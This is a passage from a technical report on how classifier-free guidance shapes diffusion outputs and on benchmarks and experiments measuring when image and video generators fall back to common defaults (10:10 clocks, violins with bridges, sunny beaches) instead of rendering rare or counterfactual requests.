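where z is the starting noise that would lead to a given image, scaled so that the factor's peak is at z = 0. The favoured image is thus the one that the sampler would produce from no noise at all. The reason is that the magnified picture would need starting noise with a variance of w, while real samplers go on using a variance of 1. They seldom start far enough out to reach the outlying images.

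This concentration has a limit, because (w − 1)/(2w) approaches one half as the scale grows. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the reweighting acts like a bell curve that is never narrower than the clusters' original spread, so the output does not shrink to a single image.

They worked out in full the case of two equally common outcomes on a line. The same derivation covers unequal ones. Let 20 out of 21 prompted images be sunny and the rest snowy, with the two clusters well apart. At a scale of 1, snow appears when the starting noise is more than 1.67 standard deviations out on one side. At scale w, the cutoff moves to 1.67 × √w. The outcome is the reverse of the earlier calculation:

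| Guidance scale | Snow in the tilted density, if the unprompted model favours sun by 1000 to 1 | Snow in the model of Pfrommer and colleagues, where the unprompted model has no preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.9% |
| 4 | More than 99.9% | 0.04% |

Lee and colleagues describe guidance in terms similar to those in the right-hand column. They write that a larger guidance scale biases generation towards the well-learned, high-probability regions of the prompted distribution. For this prompt, those regions would be the sunny beaches.

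Pfrommer and colleagues checked their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent text-to-image model, and on models they trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object. They grouped each prompt's images into clusters and tracked them as the guidance scale rose. The images moved outwards along the direction that distinguished their cluster and showed no net movement along random directions. Some models produced badly distorted pictures when started from zero noise, so to find the favoured image, the researchers removed the coarse structure from the starting noise and kept the fine grain.

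The most relevant check used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions at a guidance scale of 1, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. The researchers generated 512 images from FLUX-Klein-9B at each scale and used a vision-language model to sort them. As the scale rose, the version shown by the near-zero-noise image appeared in a growing share of the images, but the other still appeared in some.

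The prompts in these examples left the detail open, so the results show guidance strengthening a default, not overriding an instruction. The theory also has gaps for rare requests. It assumes that the prompted and unprompted clusters have equal spread, which the researchers call unrealistic, and that the network has learned both distributions perfectly. It leaves out the biases that arise when a model generalises to a prompt unlike those in its training data.

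There is also evidence that unprompted predictions are less crude than this. Metzer and colleagues used the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5's two predictions to estimate what fraction of the model's unprompted range each prompt covers. For prompts of increasing detail, the estimates tracked the share of matching photographs in COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The two predictions together must therefore contain some information about how common things are. In the same model, strengthening "a dog in space" had a smaller downside than strengthening "a dog", as one would expect if guidance had more of a prior to remove. This comparison used the ideal tilted densities rather than actual samples, and the pattern did not hold consistently in other models.

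Neither column of the table is likely to be right for every request. An unprompted prediction may well capture that most beaches are sunny but miss finer regularities, such as the number of fingers on a waving hand. Guidance could then help produce the snow while making a six-fingered hand less likely.

### What happens as the scale rises

For ordinary prompts, some guidance is clearly better than none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Ctrl*, used 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO to compare three models without guidance and at their default scales. The CLIP score, which measures how well a separate network matches an image to its caption, rose in all three:

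| Model | CLIP score without guidance | CLIP score with guidance | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.340 | 0.368 | 41.7 | 21.4 |
| FLUX-dev | 0.327 | 0.369 | 52.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.363 | 0.382 | 24.9 | 35.4 |

FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Guidance improved FID considerably for two of the models but worsened it for Qwen-Image, whose unguided images were already the closest to real ones. Wang and colleagues report that at large guidance scales, alignment continued to improve but image quality and realism dropped significantly.

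Jin and colleagues traced part of that damage to the size of the values in the compressed version of the image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 works on. In a test with 100 COCO prompts, these values grew as the guidance scale rose, and larger values went with more saturated colours. They also proved, for data simplified to a mixture of clusters, that guidance pushes a sample outwards whenever its cluster lies on the outer edge of the data. A request for something extreme might therefore produce a distorted image at a lower guidance scale than a request for something typical, though the COCO prompts were everyday ones such as "a bathroom with a toilet and a bathtub".

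Variety also falls as guidance increases, at a rate that depends on the prompt. Metzer and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 at several guidance scales. With no extra guidance, each prompt gave a wide range of layouts, lighting and poses. At a scale of 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, every corgi in space had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still differed in building and framing at a scale of 13. The corgi images show that guidance can preserve an unusual request and still impose a default on everything the prompt didn't mention.

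A single setting may therefore suit some requests and not others. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses the scale separately at each step. It tries several scales, scores the resulting noisy images with small evaluator networks, and keeps the scale with the best score. The scores reflect qualities such as fit to the prompt, likely human preference, legible lettering and correct counts. Trying more scales adds little computation, because the diffusion model makes its two predictions only once per step.

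Papalampidi and colleagues applied the method to Imagen 3 and ranked a varied set of prompts by the average scale it chose. A request for a peacock fanning its plumage, a panda walking and a jellyfish swimming in the ocean ranked near the top, and one for a thin white line in the sand at sunrise ranked near the bottom. The researchers conclude that prompts with several parts need much stronger guidance than simple or creative ones. The evidence is weak because it consists of a few examples from the two ends of the ranking. It is also somewhat circular, because the evaluator for fit to the prompt favours high scales early in generation. A high chosen scale therefore doesn't prove that the panda would have been missing at a lower one.

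The human ratings are firmer evidence, though the gains are small. On two general prompt sets, people preferred the variable scale to Imagen 3's default in 53.6% and 53.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. With evaluators for the specific skill, people preferred it in 55.5% of comparisons for lettering and 54.1% for counting. Lettering did best with strong guidance, especially in the last steps. A fixed schedule that applied guidance only in the middle steps won just 19.6% of lettering comparisons.

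For counting, the method set weaker guidance at the start. The researchers suggest that this avoids "template-like" arrangements and leaves room for different numbers of objects. If they are right, strong early guidance can lock in a usual arrangement before the number in the prompt has had much effect. That would fit the concentration that Pfrommer and colleagues describe, and it means that raising the guidance scale to fix a wrong count may make things worse.

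Scores such as CLIP measure how well an image matches the whole caption, so an image with the right beach and waves may score only slightly lower for missing the snow. The alignment measure of Metzer and colleagues uses the same two predictions as guidance, so it cannot account for a word the model never learned. A direct test for overrides would run requests like the snowy beach at several guidance scales, with many samples at each, and count how often the usual alternative appears. If the count fell as the scale increased, that would mean the model has learned the word and guidance is removing the prior. If the count stayed flat or rose, that would suggest missing evidence or a crude unprompted prediction, and the remedy would have to change the direction of guidance rather than its strength.

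### The same extrapolation in language models

Guidance also works on text. Pfrommer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which it made autoregressive language models follow their prompts more closely. The sampler computes the log-probability of each next token without the prompt and with it, extrapolates from the first value past the second, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the usual word is 1000 times more probable than the requested one without the prompt, and 20 times more probable with it, the two words become equally probable at a guidance scale of 1.77, as in the beach example.

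Guidance gives the tilted density exactly for a single token, because there are no noise levels to pass through. In a longer text, the rescaling at each step depends on the words chosen so far, so the product of the guided probabilities is not the tilted density for the whole passage.

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) works out a similar case exactly. Masked diffusion models start with every token hidden and reveal them in a varying order. The paper assumes perfect predictions and a collection of several classes of text, one of which the user requests. Guided samples followed the tilted density when there was one token, but not when there were two.

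Their formula for two tokens implies that guidance can lower the relative weight of a rare composition even when the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose a pair of tokens occurs only in the requested class, but each token also occurs separately in other classes. The pair identifies the class with certainty, so the tilted density doesn't penalize it. But the sampler must reveal one token first, and the guided odds for that token depend on how often it appears without the other in other classes. If either token alone implies a 50% chance of the requested class, the rare pair keeps a quarter of its original weight at a scale of 3 and a sixteenth at a scale of 5, compared with a pair whose tokens appear in no other class.

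## How often image generators fail on rare and counterfactual requests

The odds in the beach example were invented. Real failure rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method, and from people who try the same few prompts on each new model. Both kinds of rate depend a good deal on what the tester counts as a failure.

### A benchmark of altered natural laws

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) introduced the Counterfactual-World (CF-World) benchmark in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer arrives, until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. The researchers collected textbook principles from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write scenarios that change one of them. Five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 candidates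 and kept the 1,092 that at least two reviewers approved.

Each scenario has three matched prompts. In one scenario, the factual prompt describes a person wading in a swimming pool. The explicit counterfactual prompt adds that water has infinitely strong surface tension and describes the result, a person walking on the water. The implicit prompt includes the altered law but not the result, which the model must infer.

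Only the explicit prompts test for prior override, because they describe what the picture should show. A model that draws an ordinary pool for the implicit prompt may simply have failed to work out what the law implies.

Lei and colleagues tested 14 models, and two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, judged the images on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for eight of the models:

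| Model | Gemini judge: factual | Gemini judge: explicit | Gemini judge: implicit | Qwen judge: factual | Qwen judge: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
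| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Every model scored lower on explicit prompts than on factual ones, and lowest on implicit ones. Scores fell much less for the first three models in the table, which are closed commercial products, than for the open models.

BAGEL-CoT is a version of BAGEL that reasons before generating an image. Over five random seeds, its average implicit score was 0.285, against 0.172 for plain BAGEL. Its explicit score was also higher, at 0.435 against 0.295. The explicit prompts already describe the outcome, so reasoning must help with more than deducing it. OpenAI has since added a thinking mode to its image generator, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes the mode as turning a basic prompt into a thought-through image.

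### What a score of 0.38 means

Qwen-Image's score of 0.38 is a weighted average, not the share of its images that were right. For each prompt, Gemini wrote questions about technical quality, the key feature of the scenario, and whether the rest of the scene fits the premise. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. In the average, the key feature counts for 12 to 16 points, the rest of the scene for 7 to 9, and technical quality for 1 to 3.

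A sharp picture of an ordinary pool could therefore score between 0.04 and 0.14 on quality alone. An average of 0.38 might mean that about a third of the images were perfect and the rest were ordinary scenes, or that most images were partly right. Overrides would be common only in the first case.

Another rule sets both counterfactual scores to zero if the factual image for the same scenario scores below 0.5. This is a version of the ordinary-twin check, but the zeros count in the average, so a model's inability to draw even the factual scene can look like a counterfactual failure. Excluding those scenarios would have separated the two problems.

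The published averages limit how much this can matter. If Qwen-Image's factual scores average 0.80, at most about 40% of them can be below 0.5. In that extreme case, the remaining 60% would have perfect factual scores and an average explicit score of 0.63. So the rule could account for at most part of Qwen-Image's fall. For Nano Banana Pro, it could affect at most about 14% of scenarios.

The instructions to the judges matter too. In early tests, Qwen3-VL sometimes gave high scores to counterfactual images that still looked ordinary, so Lei and colleagues told it to be a "strict, adversarial" judge of these images and to score any ambiguity harshly. Its instructions for factual images allowed high scores despite minor flaws. Gemini's instructions allowed small defects in counterfactual images as well. Some of the drop in scores under Qwen may therefore come from its stricter standard for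 counterfactual images. Nano Banana Pro's score drops by 0.28 under Qwen and 0.17 under Gemini, and GPT-Image-1.5's drops by 0.26 and 0.16. For the weaker open models, the drops are more similar under the two judges.

To check the judges against people, two annotators scored 1,000 images, half from Nano Banana Pro and half from FLUX.2-dev, without knowing which model had made them. The researchers sorted the scores into five bands and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.85, and their average score agreed with the Qwen judge at 0.76 and the Gemini judge at 0.71. The judges were less reliable on explicit counterfactual images, which matter most here, with agreement of 0.70 for Qwen and 0.58 for Gemini.

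Gemini's scores also matched human judgments much better on Nano Banana Pro's images (0.84) than on FLUX.2-dev's (0.58). Nano Banana Pro is itself a Gemini model, so the Gemini judge could favour it. The scores don't suggest this, because the judge gave higher scores than Qwen to Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0 by about the same amount.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the drop in scores. The two judges' rankings on explicit prompts had a correlation of 0.94, and the open models' average scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the test with five seeds. But a stable average over 1,092 scenarios doesn't show that the same scenarios fail each time, and predicting the result of an individual request depends on whether they do.

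### Three diagnostic tests

Lei and colleagues ran three smaller tests on the ten open models to find out why scores fell.

One test used simple symbolic scenes to make drawing easier. Its 198 prompts covered 33 rules, some in their normal form and some altered, such as gravity pointing left, right or up. The ten models scored between 0.19 and 0.61 with normal rules, averaging 0.38, and between 0.07 and 0.53 with altered rules, averaging 0.33. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. Most of the shortfall was already present with normal rules, which suggests a missing ability more than an override.

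Another test took 113 rare pairs of concepts from an earlier dataset, and Gemini supplied a common counterpart for each. The models could clearly draw the common pairs, scoring from 0.92 to 0.99. On the rare pairs they scored from 0.80 to 0.90, and each model's score fell by between 0.07 and 0.15. This is the best evidence in the study that rarity itself causes failures, since the task and scoring instructions are the same for both sets. However, the rare and common pairs contain different concepts, so some of the rare ones may also be harder to draw. A score of 0.5 could also mean that the two objects had partly merged, not that the model had reverted to something more common.

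In the last test, the researchers kept the altered law in the explicit prompts but replaced the nouns for the target object or attribute with descriptions. If a noun strongly evokes its usual picture, avoiding it should weaken the prior. All ten models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, rising from 0.42 to 0.51, which recovered about a quarter of its loss between the factual and explicit prompts. Qwen-Image gained 0.02, about 4% of its loss. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between seeds, although chance alone would seldom make all ten positive.

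Even the larger gains are hard to attribute to the prior, because a description can also state more clearly what the picture should contain, which would strengthen the evidence instead.

### Is it "prior lock-in"?

Lei and colleagues interpret the fall from factual to explicit scores as "prior lock-in". They suggest that a model can learn the link between images and real-world knowledge so thoroughly that its stronger prior makes counterfactual images harder to draw. In their main example, Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts (0.837 vs. 0.815) but lower on explicit ones (0.338 vs. 0.425) over five seeds.

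Across all ten open models, those with higher factual scores tended to have higher explicit scores. The correlation, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.93 under the Gemini judge and 0.74 under Qwen. The zeroing rule creates some of this correlation, because a model that fails more factual scenes loses more counterfactual points. Even so, nothing in these scores suggests that being good at ordinary scenes makes a model worse at unusual ones.

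A factual score measures how well a model draws a person wading in a pool, not how strongly it favours wading over walking on the water. To measure the strength of that prior, someone would have to leave the outcome open and count what the model draws, as Dai and colleagues did for stereotypes.

The diagnostics also fit the lock-in account poorly. Lei and colleagues conclude that the names of objects are not the main source of failure, and that following rules is a bigger bottleneck than combining visual elements. If models often fail at rules that agree with experience, the prior isn't needed to explain why they fail at altered ones. The prior could still explain the effect for rare pairs, but that effect is about a tenth of the scale, while Qwen-Image's explicit score is more than 0.4 below its factual score.

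The researchers describe some failed images in which the swimmer sinks as usual and others that are wrong in other ways, but they don't give the share of each. They already have a scoring question for the factual outcome of every scenario. Applying it to the failed images from explicit prompts would give a rough rate of overrides.

### Counterfactual edits that people rejected

Failure rates can also come from efforts to make test images for other models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, needed pictures that defy expectation, such as a three-legged animal, to test vision-language models. They had Gemini edit ordinary pictures, changing a single property in each. Two annotators, who didn't know what each edit was meant to show, then labelled every image. The researchers kept an image only if both annotators chose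 the intended answer and approved its quality.

They rejected 426 of 936 candidates, or 46%. The rate varied widely with the property:

| Edited property | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36.4% |

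Pink tigers and diamond-shaped stop signs are uncommon in photographs, but nearly nine in ten edits of these kinds were good enough. A request evidently doesn't fail just because it contradicts experience. Changing colour may be easier because the model can apply it to an existing shape, whereas changing the number of legs requires new anatomy.

Wang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with generators favouring familiar attributes and arrangements, but not all the rejections are overrides, because they also rejected images for blur, cropping, visible edges and legs that were hard to count. They give no comparable rate for ordinary edits, such as adding a second bird to a picture, so it isn't clear how much of the 46% is due to the unusual content. Editing also differs from generating an image from a prompt alone, because the model's input includes the ordinary version.

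### Clocks stuck at ten past ten

Researchers can count overrides directly in images of clocks, because the hands show whether the model drew the requested time and, if not, which time it drew instead. Watch advertisements have typically shown 10:10 for decades, and image generators tend to draw that time too.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open models on prompts for clocks showing 48 different times in 20 styles. Fewer than 1% of the images had both hands within 6 degrees of the correct position. That standard is strict, since 6 degrees is one minute on the minute hand, but the hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, so the models would have done poorly under a looser one too.

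An average error of 90 degrees doesn't prove an override, because a model that placed the hands at random would have the same average error over these 48 times as one that always drew 10:10. But the researchers do report a pronounced bias towards 10:10 in the images.

In the same study, models had to draw fractions of round objects such as pizzas, and they came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20% of the time. Although this is much higher than the success rate on clocks, a model could match it by ignoring the request and drawing half a pizza every time, which would be close enough for 15 of the 71 fractions tested, or 21%. The correlation between the requested and drawn fractions was almost exactly zero.

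Güzelant and colleagues then trained one of the models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 10,406 clock pictures in which 10:10 was rarer than the average time. Accuracy stayed below 1% when the model received the requested time as ordinary text, but rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks, when it received the time as specially encoded angles. A training set without the usual bias was therefore not enough. The model also needed a usable link between the request and the angles, which in Bayesian terms is the evidence rather than the prior.

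Newer models do better, though very unevenly. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 generators in October 2026 on a platform that offers many companies' models. Each image had three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images.

The 20 current models then had to draw 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of the images. When it described the position of each hand in words, the share was 30%, which was not clearly different. Adding a drawing of the three dials to that description raised the share to 75%.

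Two AI models read the clocks without knowing the requested times. They put 96% of the dials in the same category, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. This is better than asking a judge whether the picture matches the prompt, because knowing the requested time can't sway the models' readings. If both models misread a dial in the same way, the error would still go unnoticed, and nobody had yet checked a random sample of the dials they agreed on.

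The choice of score makes a large difference even here. With the times in digits, 34% of the images had all three clocks right, while 43% of the individual clocks were right. Under tighter tolerances, only 19% of the images passed. Among the 12 models also available on a second platform, the figure was 52%, because those models were better overall.

When the prompt gave the time in digits, 309 clocks were wrong, unreadable or otherwise unusable. Of these, 136 (44%) showed 10:10, and only those are overrides in the strict sense. Most of the others showed a different wrong time, and a few had the two hands swapped. Counting all 309 as overrides would more than double the true number.

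The results for individual models also separate prior strength from failure:

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested | Images fully right with digits | Images fully right with description and drawn dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
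| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro has a strong default but follows the request every time. Ideogram 4.5 never gets all three clocks right when the time is given in digits, even though it rarely defaults to 10:10. A forecast based only on the default would have been wrong for both models. The difference seems to come from how well each model connects "2:35" to the angles of the clock hands. MAI Image 2.5 is closer to a pure case of the default overriding the prompt, since every clock stayed at 10:10 whether the prompt gave no time, digits or a description, yet the model could draw the right angles when it had a picture to follow.

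Each cell has only nine images, so small differences between models mean little. But the second platform, with 18 images per cell, produced similar results for the models it offered.

These results also cover successors to two models in CF-World. Nano Banana 2.1 did far better than Nano Banana Pro. OpenAI's two 2.5 models, named Sunburst and Flare in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, drew every requested time on both platforms. That is a real advance on clocks, but it doesn't show how these models would do on altered laws of physics. OpenAI has since released another version, covered in its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*.

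### Rerunning famous prompts

A full wine glass is one of the prompts that became well known because image generators kept failing them. *All benchmarks*, from OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many AI models, includes a request for a glass of white wine filled to the brim. OpenRouter says this tests "whether a model follows the prompt or the prior" because almost every wine photo in the training data shows a glass about a third full. That is a sensible guess about the data, but OpenRouter gives no count to support it.

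In *Why Can’t ChatGPT: Draw a Full Glass of Wine?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that the problem was with DALL-E, an older OpenAI image model, and appeared to be solved in its replacement.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has done this kind of retesting more systematically. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2024), he gave ChatGPT-4o 17 requests, most of them for odd objects or body parts. It had three attempts at each, and after a wrong picture Davis described what was wrong. It still failed on 11 of the requests.

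One request was for "a violin with strings but no bridge". The bridge is the small piece of wood that holds the strings above the body. ChatGPT produced three almost identical violins, all with a bridge, but wrote that the bridge was gone and the strings lay flat. The language part of the system could evidently state the request correctly. The failure looks like an override, because the wrong output was an ordinary violin with a bridge every time. The wording may have made it worse. Captions that mention a violin's bridge presumably tend to go with pictures that show one, so the word "bridge" could have made a bridge more likely to appear.

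When Davis (2025) repeated the requests in July 2025, the violin was right on the first attempt. Four of the 11 requests that had failed earlier failed again, as did one new request. Davis reported no failures among the requests that had previously succeeded. That last result matters because even an unchanged model will succeed by luck on some prompts that it failed once, but luck should also make it fail on some that had succeeded.

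A rerun like this can show that a system has an ability, but not how reliable that ability is. It showed by July 2025 that ChatGPT could draw a violin without a bridge. At the usual 95% confidence level, though, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%. Allowing three attempts with feedback also raises the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 78% of requests would succeed within three attempts.

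A pass or fail score can also hide a change in why a request failed. Davis's request for a bicycle with no wheels failed in both years. In 2024 the bicycle kept its wheels through all three attempts, which is consistent with the prior overriding the instruction. In 2025 the first picture had a front wheel, but by the last attempt Davis's only complaint was that the chain was wrong. That is an error in drawing a bicycle rather than a failure to follow the unusual part of the request. The request for an airplane with eagle's wings failed in both years because the airplane had eagle's wings in addition to its ordinary ones.

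Success on a famous prompt is even weaker evidence about requests in general, because developers can train for a well-known failure, either directly or by adding suitable pictures. Such a fix can be narrow. Güzelant and colleagues had to train separate versions of their model for clocks and for fractions, although both tasks mainly involve drawing angles on a circle. However, the fraction model did work on objects that weren't in its training examples, such as waffles and stained glass.

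To find out, testers can change the details that made the prompt famous. They could vary the wine glass prompt with other drinks, vessels and unusual fill levels, and the violin prompt with a cello without a bridge or a guitar without tuning pegs. Each request would need many samples and the usual checks for an override. Even then, good results on one kind of request may not carry over to another. Nano Banana Pro scored highest of the 14 models on CF-World's explicit counterfactual prompts, but when Cazzaniga asked it for three clock times in digits, it got all three right in only 3 of 27 images across the two platforms.

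## Experiments that push image and video generators off their defaults

Failure rates show how often a generator returns the common version of a scene, but not why. Interfering with the suspected cause tests this more directly. Suppose a model is asked for a snowy beach and draws a sunny one. If cancelling its bias towards sunny beaches makes the snow appear, that bias was probably part of the problem, and the model could already draw a snowy beach.

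A successful correction doesn't show whether the prior was too strong or the evidence too weak, because log-odds add, so weakening the prior shifts the balance in the same way as strengthening the evidence. A correction might also help just by disturbing the sampling process, so researchers need to compare it with an irrelevant one. They also need to check that the requested content appears, because a method can remove the default sunny beach without producing the requested scene.

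### Removing the common version from the guidance

Kang and Zwicker call their method Default Completion Repulsion (DCR). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first rewrites the prompt, replacing the unusual part with its most common counterpart. "A snowy beach with waves" becomes "a tropical beach with waves", and "a canoe placed in a dry canyon" becomes "a canoe on a calm river". The researchers reviewed the rewrites by hand.

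At each step, Mochi then makes three noise predictions instead of two: one for the original prompt p, one for the common prompt p′ and one for the empty prompt. DCR uses them to calculate two pushes:

g = w · [ε(x_t, p) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

h = 3 · [ε(x_t, p′) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

The first is the usual push of classifier-free guidance at scale w. The second is the same calculation for the common prompt, at a smaller scale. The difference d = h − g points from the request towards the default, and DCR removes the part of g that lies along it:

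g* = g − r · [max(d·g, 0) / ‖d‖²] · d

The factor r is 0 for the first fifth of sampling, rises to 1 over the next three fifths, and is 0 again for the last fifth. If d·g is negative, DCR leaves the step unchanged.

Suppose each push had two components, one for the beach and one for snow, where a negative snow value means sun. At a guidance scale of 4, let g be (4, 1) and h be (6, −1). Then d is (2, −2), and the full correction gives (2.5, 2.5). The push towards snow more than doubles, but the push towards the beach falls by over a third. If h were (4, −1) instead, d·g would be negative and DCR would do nothing, even though the common prompt still favours sun.

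### Results on 400 prompts

The test set has 50 prompts in each of eight categories: environment, time of day, location of objects, attributes, scale, context, material and crowding. Examples include "a rainbow at night in the sky", "a tiny bench on a coin" and "a lightly crowded subway platform during peak hours". GPT-4o looked at frames from each video together with both prompts, scored the video from 1 to 5, and decided whether it had collapsed to the common version. The collapse rate is therefore close to a direct measure of how often overrides happen.

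| Model or method | Collapsed to the common version | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 52% | 3.19 |
| Mochi | 47% | 3.84 |
| Mochi with a negative prompt | 44% | 3.04 |
| HunyuanVideo | 38% | 3.98 |
| Mochi with DCR | 31% | 4.13 |

The fall from 47% to 31% across 400 prompts is too large to be due to chance. It was largest for prompts about materials, such as "a melting ice sculpture in a snowy field", where collapses fell from 72% to 18%.

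The absolute rates are less certain, because GPT-4o's two verdicts don't fully agree. Under the scoring instructions, a video that has collapsed entirely gets a 2. If every collapsed Mochi video had scored 2 or less, the average could not have exceeded 3.58, but it was 3.84. GPT-4o must therefore have marked some videos as collapsed while giving them a 3 or higher, a score that means both elements were at least partly present. GPT-4o also wrote the common prompts, and Kang and Zwicker leave validation by independent human viewers to future work.

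### Why negative prompts do badly

Many image tools let users enter a negative prompt describing what they don't want. It usually replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so the sampler steers the output away from the unwanted scene. Using DCR's common prompts as negative prompts reduced Mochi's collapses only slightly overall and made the videos much worse. For the rainbow at night, the frames were nearly black. In the context category, which includes "a library on a beach", collapses rose from 32% to 54%.

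In the two-component example, at a scale of 4, the negative prompt subtracts (6, −1), three times the common prompt's push, from the usual (4, 1), which leaves (−2, 2). The push toward snow increases, but the sampler now pushes away from the beach because the negative prompt's tropical beach is also a beach.

In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 a negative prompt containing only the ordinary nouns, which did not improve its scores. On a 100-point scale, the average fell from 80.0 to 79.5 for unusual properties and from 77.0 to 66.5 for prompts joining several rare objects.

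### Do the common prompt and the guidance predict failure?

The earlier tropical beach check showed that a common prompt can reproduce what Mochi makes from the rare one. Kang and Zwicker make the same comparison for two more prompts, but the matches are looser. When asked for a rainbow at night, Mochi drew one in daylight or twilight, and the common prompt produced a similar twilight scene. For "a glowing clay pot", Mochi made a glowing sphere, while the common prompt produced a dimly lit clay pot. Running the common prompt may therefore show what an override would look like, but not how likely one is.

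On average, Kang and Zwicker's measurements of the guidance barely distinguish the prompts that failed from those that succeeded. They recorded the guidance while regenerating 40 videos that GPT-4o had judged successful with DCR and all 124 that it had judged collapsed. The cosine of the angle between the two prompts' directions, which is 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.62 for the successes and 0.64 for the failures. In both groups, DCR was active on 63.9% of the steps in its working period and removed about 9% of the guidance.

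However, only 72 of the 124 earlier failures failed again. Either the result varies from run to run, or the researchers, who judged the new videos themselves, were more lenient than GPT-4o. The "failure" group therefore contained many videos that turned out well, which would make any real difference look smaller. The comparison also uses failures that remained despite DCR, so it doesn't test whether the same angles predict plain Mochi's failures.

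The averages for the eight categories suggest that they might. In the success group, the cosine was 0.79 for materials, where plain Mochi collapsed on 72% of prompts, and 0.36 for context, where it collapsed on 32%. Across all eight categories, the correlation between the cosine and Mochi's collapse rate, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.76. The odds account would predict this, because if the rare and common prompts push in nearly the same direction, the unusual word adds little evidence. But eight categories are very few, and crowding fits poorly, with a cosine of 0.79 but a collapse rate of 44%. The correlation could also arise because GPT-4o is worse at telling the two versions apart when the prompts are similar.

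The 72 repeated failures had several causes. In 21, the correction had removed content that both prompts shared, as with the beach in the worked example. In 18 the correction had some effect but was too weak, and in 17 it had almost none. In 9, the video showed a typical scene that the common prompt did not cover. These counts depend partly on the order in which the researchers applied their rules. By a broader count, 42 of the 72 videos showed something other than the common prompt's scene. The researchers compared 29 of those with plain Mochi's output, and none matched it. Pushing a model off its default can evidently produce something that is neither the default nor what was requested.

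### Borrowing from a more frequent concept

*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) guides the sampler with a more common version of the request, which keeps the unusual attribute but changes the noun. For "a hairy frog", GPT-4o supplies "a hairy animal", and the sampler alternates between the two prompts before finishing with the original alone. GPT-4o also rates how much visual detail the attribute needs, and the alternation lasts from 5 to 40 of the 50 steps depending on that rating. Shapes generally need fewer alternating steps than textures, because the rough outline of an image forms early.

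Park and colleagues got the idea from a test in which they asked Stable Diffusion 3 for flower-patterned animals of many kinds. The model did worse on animals whose names were rarer in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. They measured rarity for the animals alone, not for flower-patterned ones. Using the prompt "a flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps improved the results considerably, so the model could do better than it had with the plain prompt.

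The paper's theory treats the model's estimate for a rare prompt, such as "furry frog", as correct on average but far too spread out along the attribute, in this case furriness. It includes no pull towards a default, so in this report's terms the method repairs weak evidence. In the numerical example, the estimate has a standard deviation of 20 instead of the true 1. Giving the common prompt "furry dog" a fifth of the weight cuts this to about 2.2, but also moves the animal a fifth of the way from frog to dog.

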